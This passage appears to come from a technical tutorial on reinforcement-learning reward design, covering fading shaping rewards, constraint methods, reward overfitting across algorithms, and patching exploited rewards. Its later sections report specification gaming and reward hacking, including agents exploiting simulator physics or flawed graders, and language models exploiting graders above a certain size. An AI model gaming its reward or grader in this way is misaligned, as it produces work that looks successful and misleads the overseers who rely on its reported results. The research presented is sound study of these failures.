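Once $\beta$ is zero, the agent can't gain anything by exploiting the shaping reward. It may still not find the best policy for the task, because it starts from the policy it learned with shaping. *PhysEDA* sets $T$ to the full length of training, 200 epochs, so $\beta$ reaches zero only at the end and is below 0.01 for only about the last 13 epochs. A designer who wants the agent to spend time on the task reward alone has to choose a $T$ shorter than the run.

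Fading out the shaping reward takes almost no extra computation, but the schedule adds settings to tune. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of rewards that change during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists this extra tuning and too much early shaping as the main risks. Bahrpeyma suspects that a schedule tuned on one task doesn't transfer to another.

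One alternative is to fade the learning aid according to the agent's progress. *EaDex* (2026) trains a pair of robot hands to move objects along paths from human demonstrations, with extra rewards for imitating the demonstration and for touching the object. It lowers the imitation weights only when the hands consistently make stable contact. It doesn't fade the contact reward, so the final training reward still includes a hint about how to do the task.

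How quickly the reward changes may matter too. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) studies robots that start with a simple base reward and later switch to the full reward, and compares instant, linear and cosine transitions. The researchers expected that an instant switch would suddenly shift the agent's value estimates and perhaps destabilize the policy, while a very slow one would waste computation. They also thought faster switches might be safe in their case, because the base reward is part of the full one.

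### Raising a crash penalty to its true value

A crash penalty that is too harsh for an untrained car can start small and grow. With the earlier returns of 10 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, and a return of $-c$ for a crash, a car that arrives on a fraction $p$ of its trips does better by driving than by parking as long as

$$c < \frac{10p}{1-p}$$

The penalty has to stay below 90 at a 90% success rate, below 190 at 95%, and below 990 at 99%. The penalty of 1,995, which matched the crash rate of drunk teenagers on a 10 km route, requires a success rate of about 99.5%.

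If the penalty grows on a fixed timetable, a car that learns more slowly than planned will reach a point where parking scores better than driving, and it will stop practising. It is safer to raise the penalty only when the measured success rate is high enough that driving will still score better by some margin. If the success rate never reaches 99.5%, parking is the better choice under the true reward, and the car isn't ready to drive.

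### Finishing on the task reward alone

A designer can also train in two stages, first with the shaped reward and then with only the task reward. The second stage optimizes the task as the designer stated it, but it works only if the first stage produced an agent that sometimes succeeds. The three-million-step checkpoint in the table succeeds in nearly half its episodes, so the success flag gives plenty of information. If the second stage starts from the five-million-step checkpoint instead, every return is zero and the flag is as useless as it was for an untrained arm. The designer should start from the checkpoint with the best task metric, even if a later one has a higher shaped return.

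The switch can also make the value function inaccurate. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that keeps holding the cube up has an expected return of about 225 under the dense reward but at most 1 under the success flag. Right after the switch, the old estimates are far too high, so they give the algorithm misleading signals about which actions are good. One remedy is to keep the policy fixed for a while and train only the value function on the new reward.

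Algorithms that learn from stored experience have a related problem, because the stored rewards may have been computed with an earlier $\beta$. If the program stores the task reward and shaping reward separately, it can recompute their sum with the current $\beta$. Bahrpeyma warns that the value function still has a moving target, because the rewards change as $\beta$ does. He found no controlled study comparing ways of storing the rewards.

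### Separate value functions and discounts

The value function has less to relearn if the agent keeps one for each reward:

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma_{\text{task}} \hat V_{\text{task}}(s') \qquad y_F = f + \gamma_F \hat V_F(s')$$

$r$ and $f$ are the task and shaping rewards for one step, and each $y$ is the target for its own value function. The algorithm uses these to calculate two *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. It updates the policy with the weighted sum $A_{\text{task}} + \beta A_F$. Changing $\beta$ changes only the weight in this sum, so both value functions remain correct for the current policy.

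Knox points out that separate functions can also have different discount factors. In the cube task, which runs at 20 steps a second, the designer could use 0.999 for the success flag and 0.95 for the reaching bonus. A success ten seconds away would then keep 82% of its value, while a reaching bonus three seconds away would keep only about 5%. The bonus would guide the arm's next movements without affecting its longer plans much.

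Separate value functions require adding and training a second value output. They don't prevent the agent from exploiting the shaping reward, because the policy still maximizes a combination of the task and shaping rewards. If the two rewards have different discounts, that combination is also harder to check on paper, because no single discounted return describes it.

### Requiring the shaped agent to do well on the task

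Two related methods adjust the balance automatically. They train the agent on both rewards, but require it to do at least as well on the task reward as a reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$J$ is the expected task return, $H$ is the expected shaping return and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. In practice, the agent trains on the reward $(1+\alpha)r + f$, and the program adjusts $\alpha$ (alpha) as training goes on:

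$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \alpha - \eta\,[J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})]\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast $\alpha$ changes. If the agent does worse than the reference on the task, $\alpha$ rises and the task reward counts for more. If it does better, $\alpha$ falls and the shaping gets more influence. The program trains both policies at the same time on shared data.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) applies this to *exploration bonuses*, which are rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. The ideal reference is the best possible policy for the task reward, but nobody knows that policy in advance, so the method uses a second policy that learns from the task reward alone as the reference.

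The tests covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. The main measure was the *probability of improvement*, roughly the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game. An agent with an ordinary, fixed-weight bonus beat one with no bonus 49% of the time, so on average the bonus didn't help. The constrained agent beat the one with no bonus 65% of the time (confidence interval 62% to 67%), and it beat one whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule 59% of the time. In most games, the weight on the task reward rose during training, as it would under a fading schedule, but in some it fell.

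The gain seems to come mostly from avoiding harm in games that don't need a bonus. In the games where the ordinary bonus helped, the constrained agent's average score was 436, compared with 385 for the ordinary bonus, but the confidence intervals (109 to 875 and 86 to 757) were too wide to show a clear difference. With a different kind of bonus, the gains were less consistent.

In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) require the agent to match one trained only on the shaping reward. They changed the reference because, in robotics, an agent trained on the task reward alone is often so bad that beating it means little. They tested their method on 29 simulated robot tasks, using the benchmarks' own dense rewards, and it beat training on the dense reward alone 62% of the time. Adding the task reward to the dense reward did slightly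 worse than the dense reward alone, perhaps because no single weight suits all the tasks.

They also gave 12 graduate students a short time to write dense rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Half the students used the new method while they worked and half used PPO, and the researchers then trained agents with both methods on all 12 finished rewards. On a scale where 1 is the performance of PPO with the benchmark's own reward, the new method averaged 0.94 and PPO averaged 0.44, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of runs. The new method did significantly better on nine of the 12 rewards. Two of the rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

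That is a large gain from rewards that people wrote quickly, though it comes from a single task. Both studies also come from the same laboratory. Lee and colleagues note that their method is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, and that training two policies takes a lot of memory for large language models.

A constraint is also weak when its reference performs poorly. With the slippery cube, an arm trained on the dense reward alone learns to grip and never lift, so its success rate is zero and any other arm satisfies Lee and colleagues' constraint, including one that also never lifts. The version from Chen and colleagues might do better, because the reference arm could learn to lift from the shaped arm's early successes. But lifting gives about 125 less dense reward and 0.5 more successes per episode, so the success flag would need a weight of more than about 250 for lifting to be the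 better choice.

### The option with a proof

Potential-based shaping adds $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ (phi) gives each state a score. The scores of intermediate states cancel over an episode, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term doesn't change the best policy. The proof requires $\Phi$ to stay fixed, and a weight $\beta$ that changes during training has to enter the formula as $\gamma\beta_{k+1}\Phi(s') - \beta_k\Phi(s)$, as Bahrpeyma explains. *PhysEDA* multiplies the whole term by a changing weight instead, so the proof doesn't strictly cover its schedule. Shaping that preserves the best policy also doesn't always speed up learning. In Lee and colleagues' tests, potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, although they used the benchmarks' dense rewards as $\Phi$, which may be a poor choice. *Confounding Robust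 Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) gives another possible reason: PPO adds up rewards over many steps, so most of the shaping cancels before it can affect learning.

### Choosing a method

Bahrpeyma offers a decision guide that starts from the task. If several rows apply, the earlier one takes priority.

| Task | Where to start | Strongest guarantee available |
|---|---|---|
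| Several agents share the credit | Potential-based rewards for each agent's contribution | Keeps the same equilibria |
| A trustworthy formal specification exists | Potentials built from the specification | Keeps the best policy |
| Preserving the objective is critical for safety | Potentials from the agent's own value estimates, corrected exploration bonuses, or a potential written by hand | Keeps the best policy |
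| People can only compare behaviours | A reward learned from the comparisons | None relative to a task reward |
| Live human feedback is available | Treat the feedback as advice and reduce its influence over time | Limited or none |
| Designing the reward is the bottleneck and computation is plentiful | A program that searches for the reward | Selection by measured performance, without a proof |
| None of these | Value-based potentials or corrected bonuses | Keeps the best policy |

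No row of the guide starts with a fading schedule. The guide favours methods with a proof, which makes sense when changing the objective would be dangerous, but a designer whose agent isn't learning at all may care more about speed. Its default also carries some risk. When the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, the reward depends on the estimates it is training, and Bahrpeyma lists the resulting instability as the main danger. The guide is one researcher's judgment, and he says his review isn't a systematic survey. None of the 21 entries he counted for shaping rewards that change during training both chose its shaping by measured performance and provably kept the best policy.

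### When separation fails

People can sometimes recognise a natural-looking walk or a helpful answer without being able to write a task reward for it. Bahrpeyma notes that it then makes no sense to ask whether shaping preserves the best policy for the task, since no task reward defines that policy. The designer can still keep evaluation separate from training by asking people to compare episodes from different checkpoints and choosing the final policy by their answers. These comparisons shouldn't be the ones used to train the agent.

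In other cases the task reward exists, but it's unclear which terms belong in it, as with the robot arm's jerk penalty. Lee and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that should walk fast, where a reward for moving like a person might stop it from finding a faster gait. That reward is shaping unless the robot has to work around people who would find a strange gait alarming. To test this, the designer can fade the term out and look at the result. If they wouldn't accept a faster robot with an odd gait, the term belongs in the task reward.

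An agent's performance may also collapse when the shaping fades. If its success rate was already low, the task reward may give it too little to learn from, and the designer has to return to an earlier checkpoint and restore some shaping. If the success rate drops sharply just after a sudden change in $\beta$, outdated value estimates are a likelier cause, and a slower fade or separate value functions may fix it.

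In a different kind of failure, the task return stays high but people like the behaviour less, as when Hopper leaps at the end of an episode. More shaping might hide this, but the mistake is in the task reward.

Some agents may perform well only while a little shaping remains. In that case, the designer can keep a small $\beta$ and still choose the final policy by the task metric, but should report the shaping as part of the training reward.

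## Testing whether a reward is overfitted to its algorithm and settings

A designer who logs the task return separately can see when a training reward stops serving the task. But a log from one learning context can't show whether the same reward would work with another algorithm or a different learning rate.

Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if it beats an alternative in the contexts where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of contexts. Let $D_1$ be the contexts used for tuning, $D$ the wider range, and $\bar M(r, D)$ the average task metric of the agents that come out of training on reward $r$ in the contexts $D$. Then $r_1$ is overfitted to $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ for which

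$$\bar M(r_1, D_1) > \bar M(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{and} \quad \bar M(r_1, D) < \bar M(r_2, D)$$

Here is an invented example with success rates for the cube:

| Learning context | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, discount 0.99 (used for tuning) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| PPO, discount 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| SAC, discount 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A designer who trained only with the first row's settings would choose A, which is overfitted to those settings. A could still be a valid reward, because its optimal policy might lift the cube every time and SAC might never learn that policy.

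The definition of overfitting comes from supervised learning, where a researcher fits a model to training examples and checks it on a test set. A model that has learned quirks of the training examples does well on them and badly on the test set. In reward design, the reward replaces the model and the learning contexts replace the examples.

The analogy is loose because nobody has defined a population of algorithms and settings from which to draw a test set. Whether reward A is overfitted can therefore depend on which contexts the tester includes. Designers also don't sample contexts independently. Booth and colleagues suspect that someone who has tried a reward with one algorithm will next change one of that algorithm's settings rather than switch algorithms.

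### Ranking thousands of rewards

Researchers tested for overfitting on the Hungry-Thirsty grid, where a reward function consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Each number could take one of nine values between −1 and 1. The researchers removed some reward functions that obviously misstated the task, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each one with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates.

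In a second experiment, they trained agents on 107 rewards that participants in their study had written, each valid at least when the food and water were close together. They used Q-learning, PPO, A2C (which, like PPO, trains a policy directly) and DDQN (which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network).

An agent's score was the total number of steps during training on which it wasn't hungry, so fast learning counted as well as good final behaviour. The researchers ranked the rewards by average score in each context and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, the formula used in the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 0 means no relationship.

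| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
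| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two contexts rank a pair of rewards in the same order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Changing the discount factor can make the same reward much less effective. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] averaged about 99,000 fed steps over training with a discount factor of 0.99, but about 10,000 with 0.5. Under this reward, being only hungry is slightly worse than being hungry and thirsty, so drinking lowers the reward until the creature eats. Suppose the food is five steps from the water. With a discount of 0.5, never drinking is worth −0.05/(1 − 0.5) = −0.10. Drinking and then going to eat is worth roughly −0.16, made up of −0.19 for the walk and 0.03 for all the meals that follow, so the best policy is to stay thirsty. With a discount of 0.99, the meals easily outweigh the walk.

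In that case the reward is invalid at one discount and valid at another. Changing the learning rate can't make a reward invalid, because the learning rate isn't part of the return, but it can change how well an agent learns. The reward [−1, −0.1, −0.1, 1] averaged about 61,000 at a learning rate of 0.05 and 23,000 at 0.25.

The most striking gap was between algorithms. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents averaged 232,055 fed steps out of a possible million, while A2C agents averaged 107, or about one every 47 episodes. The 0.2 for being hungry but not thirsty may be the reason, since it rewards staying at the water. The researchers chose this reward because the gap was so large, so some of the gap was probably luck. When they ran the test 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still statistically significant, but the ratio fell from more than 2,000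 to about nine.

### How far to trust the correlations

Booth and colleagues conclude that performance is mostly uncorrelated across contexts, even where the p-value is high, but a high p-value doesn't show independence. With 107 rewards, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.15, so the −0.04 between PPO and DDQN is compatible with anything from about −0.19 to 0.11. That rules out a strong relationship between the rankings but not a weak one. Among the 5,196 rewards, three of the four correlations were significantly above zero, so those rankings are slightly related.

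Chance also pulls the correlations toward zero. Each score is the average of ten noisy runs, so two batches of runs in the same context wouldn't rank the rewards identically. The table doesn't include this same-context comparison, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from changing the context. The selection of the 107 rewards also lowers the correlations. Experts wrote all of them, and the researchers dropped the ones that were invalid even in easy layouts, which removed many pairs that every algorithm would have put in the same order.

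Some rewards differed only in scale, such as [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] and [0, 0, 1, 1], which state the same task. The first gave about 300,000 fed steps with Q-learning but only about 60,000 with A2C. The second was the best of all 107 rewards for A2C. A designer could fix a mismatch like this by rescaling the reward, without rethinking its terms.

The plain task reward also did better across contexts than the low correlations would suggest. [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best reward for both PPO and A2C. Among the 5,196, the best reward at a discount of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the same task reward shifted and rescaled. The researchers retrained 1,000 agents on each context's best reward and compared it with the top three from another context. The context's own best reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the other two, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] beat the rewards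 originally ranked first for discounts of 0.8 and 0.5, by about 107,000 to 88,000 and 101,000 to 99,000. Those two rewards had presumably ranked first partly by luck.

At a learning rate of 0.25, however, it averaged about 54,000, while the best reward for that setting, [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05], averaged 77,000. That reward gives a fed creature far more when it has just become thirsty, which is an odd way to state the task.

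The experiments show that overfitting happens and can be severe. They are weak evidence about how common it is elsewhere, because they cover one tiny grid with rewards defined by four numbers. A robot task with a dozen reward terms has more room for overfitting, but it may also have more rewards that fail with every algorithm, which would raise the correlations.

### The rewards that experts discarded

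To find out whether practitioners overfit their rewards, Booth and colleagues trained agents on every reward that each participant in their study had tried. They used standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C, regardless of the participant's own algorithm and settings. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with at least one of the three algorithms, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of four steps per episode.

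Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this test. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 1,031.

This test makes overfitting easy to find, sometimes by luck. A participant with four discarded rewards, each scored with three algorithms, had twelve chances for one of them to come out ahead. When the researchers instead averaged each reward's score over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

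Neither version checks the first half of the definition. To show that P20's final reward was overfitted, the researchers would need evidence that it beat the discarded one under P20's own settings. The final reward may simply have been worse, and P20 may have chosen it after one lucky run. Either way, P20 gave up a reward that worked much better elsewhere, and didn't discover this in an hour of trial and error.

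### Comparing algorithms on a tuned reward

Overfitted rewards also distort research on algorithms. In an *ablation*, a researcher removes one component of an algorithm to see how much it contributes. Suppose an arm succeeds 90% of the time with the component and 60% without it. That looks like a contribution of 30 points. But if the researcher tuned the reward while the component was in place, the arm without it is learning from a reward made for a different algorithm. If retuning the reward brought that arm up to 88%, the component's real contribution would be two points. (These numbers are invented.)

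Patterson and colleagues distinguish an algorithm from a *fully-specified algorithm*, which is an algorithm with particular hyperparameter values. Tuned reward weights arguably belong in the specification too. If so, an experiment that tunes the reward for one algorithm and reuses it for another compares two fully-specified algorithms, one of which has been tuned more.

Meta-World, a common benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, shows how much the choice of reward can matter. Its developers replaced the original reward functions without clearly documenting the change. The old reward for one task reached about 1,200 a step, while the new ones stay between 0 and 10. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that researchers had been comparing results across the two versions. With both versions, they reran three methods for learning ten tasks at once, with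 ten runs each. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | As published | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE is 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization in the published figures, but Soft Modularization is slightly ahead when both train on the new reward. Soft Modularization's published score almost exactly matches its rerun on the old reward, so the old reward had put it at a disadvantage in the published comparison.

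These figures are all success rates, so scoring with a separate task metric didn't prevent the mistake. The training reward can still change how the methods rank. The reruns have their own bias, because McLean and colleagues took each method's hyperparameters from its original publication. PaCo may have dropped to 26.2 on the old reward partly because its settings suited the new one. However, MAML, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks, did about equally well with both versions of the reward.

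*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) tests its method on both versions because an earlier method chosen for comparison had used only the old one.

Scoring agents by the tuned reward makes things worse, because a better agent can then get a lower score. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found this in robosuite's wiping task, where an arm has to clean dirt off a table. Arms trained with new reward weights and hyperparameters had a median task score of 136, compared with 132 for those trained with new hyperparameters only. Under robosuite's default reward, the first group scored lower than the second, 127 to 134. The default reward gives an arm reward for staying in contact with the table, so an arm that leaves some dirt and keeps touching the table until the episode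 ends can collect more reward than one that finishes quickly.

### Tuning weights and hyperparameters together

A designer usually needs good hyperparameters to judge a reward, and vice versa. Dierkes and colleagues mapped this dependence in Lunar Lander with PPO. They paired each of three reward weights with each of three hyperparameters, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten agents for every combination. The best weight for distance to the pad changed a lot with the hyperparameters, the best weight for velocity changed less, and the best weight for tilt barely changed. Some weight values did badly whatever the hyperparameter.

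They then compared tuning the reward weights, the hyperparameters, or both. Their tuner, DEHB, gives many configurations a short training run and the promising ones longer runs. It scored each configuration on a separate task objective, not on the training reward, and averaged the score over three training runs. Each search could use as much training as 133 full runs of PPO or 80 of SAC. They ran every search five times and trained ten new agents with each winning configuration. The table gives median results.

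| Task | Default | Weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO (distance walked) | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC (distance walked) | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wiping, SAC (dirt removed) | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Ant, PPO (distance walked) | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO (landing time, lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

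Tuning both the reward weights and the hyperparameters did about as well as the best alternative or better on the same budget, even though the search had more settings to cover. Its advantage was clearest on the humanoid, which is hard to train. There, tuning only the weights worked better than tuning only the hyperparameters with SAC but worse with PPO, so a designer can't easily know in advance which to tune.

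The method for choosing weights mattered less. When the tuner adjusted only the hyperparameters and picked the reward weights at random each time, the humanoid with SAC still reached 5,913 and the wiping arm 134. Treating the overall scale of the reward as its own setting, separate from the ratios between the weights, helped. For the four-legged Ant robot with SAC, it raised the median from 7,625 to 8,199.

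Joint tuning doesn't prevent overfitting, because it fits the reward weights and the hyperparameters to each other. Dierkes and colleagues warn that anyone who reuses their best configurations has to use both parts together. This is fine for a designer who wants one good agent and will keep the settings fixed, but the resulting reward is a poor choice for a benchmark, where other people will use it with other algorithms.

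Some newer tuners also don't tune jointly. *HyperController* (Gornet, Kantaros and Sinopoli, 2025) adjusts only hyperparameters during training. Its agents earned the highest median reward of the tuners compared in four of five environments, but because the comparison used reward as the score, the result may not carry over to the task itself.

### A test across contexts

No standard procedure exists for testing a reward across contexts, but the results above suggest one:

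1. Choose the task metric and the contexts before tuning. A reasonable set has two or three algorithms, two discount factors, two learning rates and some variation in the environment, such as cubes that are more or less slippery. Set at least one context aside, preferably a different algorithm.
2. Tune on the remaining contexts. Give every candidate reward the same number of training runs, include the plain task reward among the candidates, and tune the hyperparameters along with the weights. If the best value lies at the edge of the range searched, widen the range, as Patterson and colleagues advise for hyperparameters.
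3. Train the winner and the runners-up again with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a run). The average that won the search is probably too high.
4. Train the finalists in the context set aside, and do it once. If the designer changes the reward after seeing the result, that context has become part of the tuning and the next test needs a new one.
5. Rank the candidates twice in one context, with separate batches of runs. The agreement between these two rankings is the most that anyone could expect between different contexts.
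6. Report the task metric for every context, the number of rewards tried, the ranges searched and the total number of training runs.

To compare algorithms, a researcher should tune the reward for each one with the same budget and score them all on the task metric. If every algorithm can learn from the plain task reward, it is simpler to train them all on that reward. Ablations need the same treatment, including a separate round of reward tuning for the version without the component.

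The test takes little compute in a small environment. Four rewards, three algorithms and ten runs per combination make 120 runs. At the speeds Booth and colleagues measured for DDQN, PPO and A2C on a desktop computer, these would take about 12 hours one after another, which is still twelve times as long as their participants had. A single joint search for the wiping arm took Dierkes and colleagues 120 hours on a computing cluster, so many teams can't repeat the search for several algorithms. They can still train agents on the two or three best rewards with one other algorithm and one other discount factor.

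How to handle a reward that fails the test depends on its use. If reward A from the cube example is for one robot that will always train with PPO at a discount of 0.99, its 90% success rate makes it the better choice, provided that new runs confirm the figure. The designer should then store the reward with its algorithm, hyperparameters and software versions, and repeat the test when any of them changes. If other people will train on the reward, B is better, even though it performs worse with the algorithm and settings the designer used for tuning.

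## Repairing a reward after the agent exploits it

Designers often find out that a reward is flawed when a trained agent earns a high return by doing something absurd. They usually respond with a *patch*, a change to the reward that should stop the behaviour, and then train the agent again. Repeated patching is a form of trial-and-error design, an *outer loop* around the learning algorithm. This loop is also an optimization, but the designer scores the results and stops when they see nothing wrong.

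A loop that ends this way tends to leave the faults that are hard to notice. Suppose a reward has five obvious faults and five subtle ones. In each round, the designer has a 90% chance of spotting and fixing any given obvious fault, and a 5% chance with a subtle one. After five rounds the obvious faults are almost certainly gone, but on average 3.9 of the subtle ones remain. (The numbers are invented, and they generously assume that no patch adds a new fault.)

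Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards they audited, and suggested that designers had already removed any by trial and error. The one loophole they did point out led a racing car to keep to the middle of the track, which is a poor racing line but looks like decent driving.

### Patching a reward for driving forward

Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for each metre it drives forward and nothing for reversing. Driving one metre forward and one metre back earns 1 and leaves the car where it started, so the best policy may be to rock back and forth until time runs out. The designer sees this and subtracts 0.5 for each metre in reverse, but each cycle still earns 0.5. Raising the penalty to 1 reduces the reward for a cycle to zero.

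A penalty of 2 per metre reversed would also stop the rocking, so a designer who checks only for rocking can't distinguish it from a penalty of 1. The difference matters when a car has to reverse 10 metres out of a dead end. With a penalty of 2, it loses 20 points and regains only 10 by covering the same distance forward, whereas with a penalty of 1 it regains all the points it lost.

Neither penalty helps if the car drives in circles. A 50-metre circle earns 50 points a lap without any reversing. A better patch replaces metres driven forward with metres taken off the remaining route. Any path that ends where it began then adds up to zero, including loops that the designer hasn't thought of. (Discounting spoils this slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that rocks one metre at a time forever collects about 0.5 in total, which is too little to matter.)

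### Comparing the bad episode with a corrected one

Before patching the reward, the designer should check whether it caused the bad behavior. Knox and colleagues' loophole check compares the return of the bad episode with that of a minimally corrected version. A higher return for the bad episode suggests a loophole.

Suppose the car reaches a destination 100 metres away, but ten times along the way it rolls back 5 metres and forward again, so it drives 150 metres forward and 50 in reverse. The corrected episode is the same trip without the rolling back.

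| Reward | With the rocking | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre forward | 150 | 100 |
| Also −0.5 per metre in reverse | 125 | 100 |
| Also −1 per metre in reverse | 100 | 100 |
| The same, and −0.1 per second at 1 metre a second | 80 | 90 |

The tie in the third row gives the agent no reason to prefer either rocking or stopping. If the designer wants the agent to arrive promptly, a small time penalty reflects a real part of the task and breaks the tie.

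If the corrected episode had scored higher under the original reward, the reward wouldn't explain the behaviour. The agent would not have learned to do better, and the designer should look at the exploration, the value estimates or the length of training. Patching the reward would then change the task to make up for a learning problem.

The test can also miss a faulty reward. Lifting and holding the slippery cube earns more dense reward than only gripping it, so the reward passes the test. But the lift often fails, and attempting it earns less on average than gripping. When success is uncertain, the designer has to compare the bad episode with the average result of attempting the better behaviour.

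An agent can exploit a reward function that gives the wrong behaviour the same reward as the right one, if the wrong behaviour is easier. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. If the blocks are the same size, a flipped block's bottom face is about as high as a stacked one's. Requiring the block to be the right way up would stop the flipping, but the arm could still earn the reward by resting the block on another object of the same height. The reward also has to require that the red block lines up with the top of the blue one.

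### Which patches are legitimate

Knox and colleagues' rule for trial and error also applies to patches. A change to the task reward has to improve how it measures outcomes, and anything that only helps learning goes into a separate shaping reward. Measuring progress along the route is a valid change to the task reward. Penalizing turns of the steering wheel would also stop the circling, but it would discourage turning at junctions too. That penalty belongs in the shaping reward, where the designer can fade it out.

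Some faults are in the training environment rather than the reward. Krakovna and colleagues count the environment as part of the task specification, and mention a simulated robot that exploited errors in the simulator's physics to slide along the ground instead of walking. The designer could penalize sliding, but correcting the physics removes the cause and also protects any other reward used with the same simulator.

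### More capable agents

A patched reward has been tested only on a particular agent, after a particular amount of training, in the environments the designer looked at. Even if that agent did nothing the designer objected to, the reward can fail when any of these changes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the effect of making the agent more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid), trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural networks, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

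With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true objective was to keep the average commute short, but the training reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it also lengthened the average commute because the cars on the ramp never arrived. A designer who had tested this reward only with a small network would not have found the exploit.

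Checking that the training reward usually agreed with the true reward would not have given much warning, because the two were still positively correlated across episodes in most cases where agents exploited the training reward. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far each policy's actions were from those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where chance is 50%.

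Four of the nine imperfect rewards did no harm even with the largest networks. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for staying alive and not shooting also scored more points as their networks got larger. Greater capability seems to matter most when the reward leaves out something that a skilled agent can sacrifice to earn more reward.

Later evidence on language models is mixed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, argues that the risk grows directly with capability. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), exploitation appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that could also work out what a flawed grader would accept. But in *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their programs' pass rates on tests the models could see and on hidden tests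 of the same specification, though the gaps were never zero.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but a model also has a gap if it honestly tries to build a database and can't make the features work together, and weaker models presumably fail this way more often. Pan and colleagues looked only for cases where the true reward falls as the agent gets better at earning the training reward. Stronger models could make fewer honest mistakes and also be better at finding exploits.

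### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, whereas the methods so far assume that the agent takes the reward literally. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer tests the robot on maps with dirt and grass, but the robot then meets lava, which the reward doesn't mention.

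The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cells of each terrain that the robot crosses. The designer writes weights $\tilde w$ but really wants $w^*$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. The first step is a model of the designer, who probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour there:

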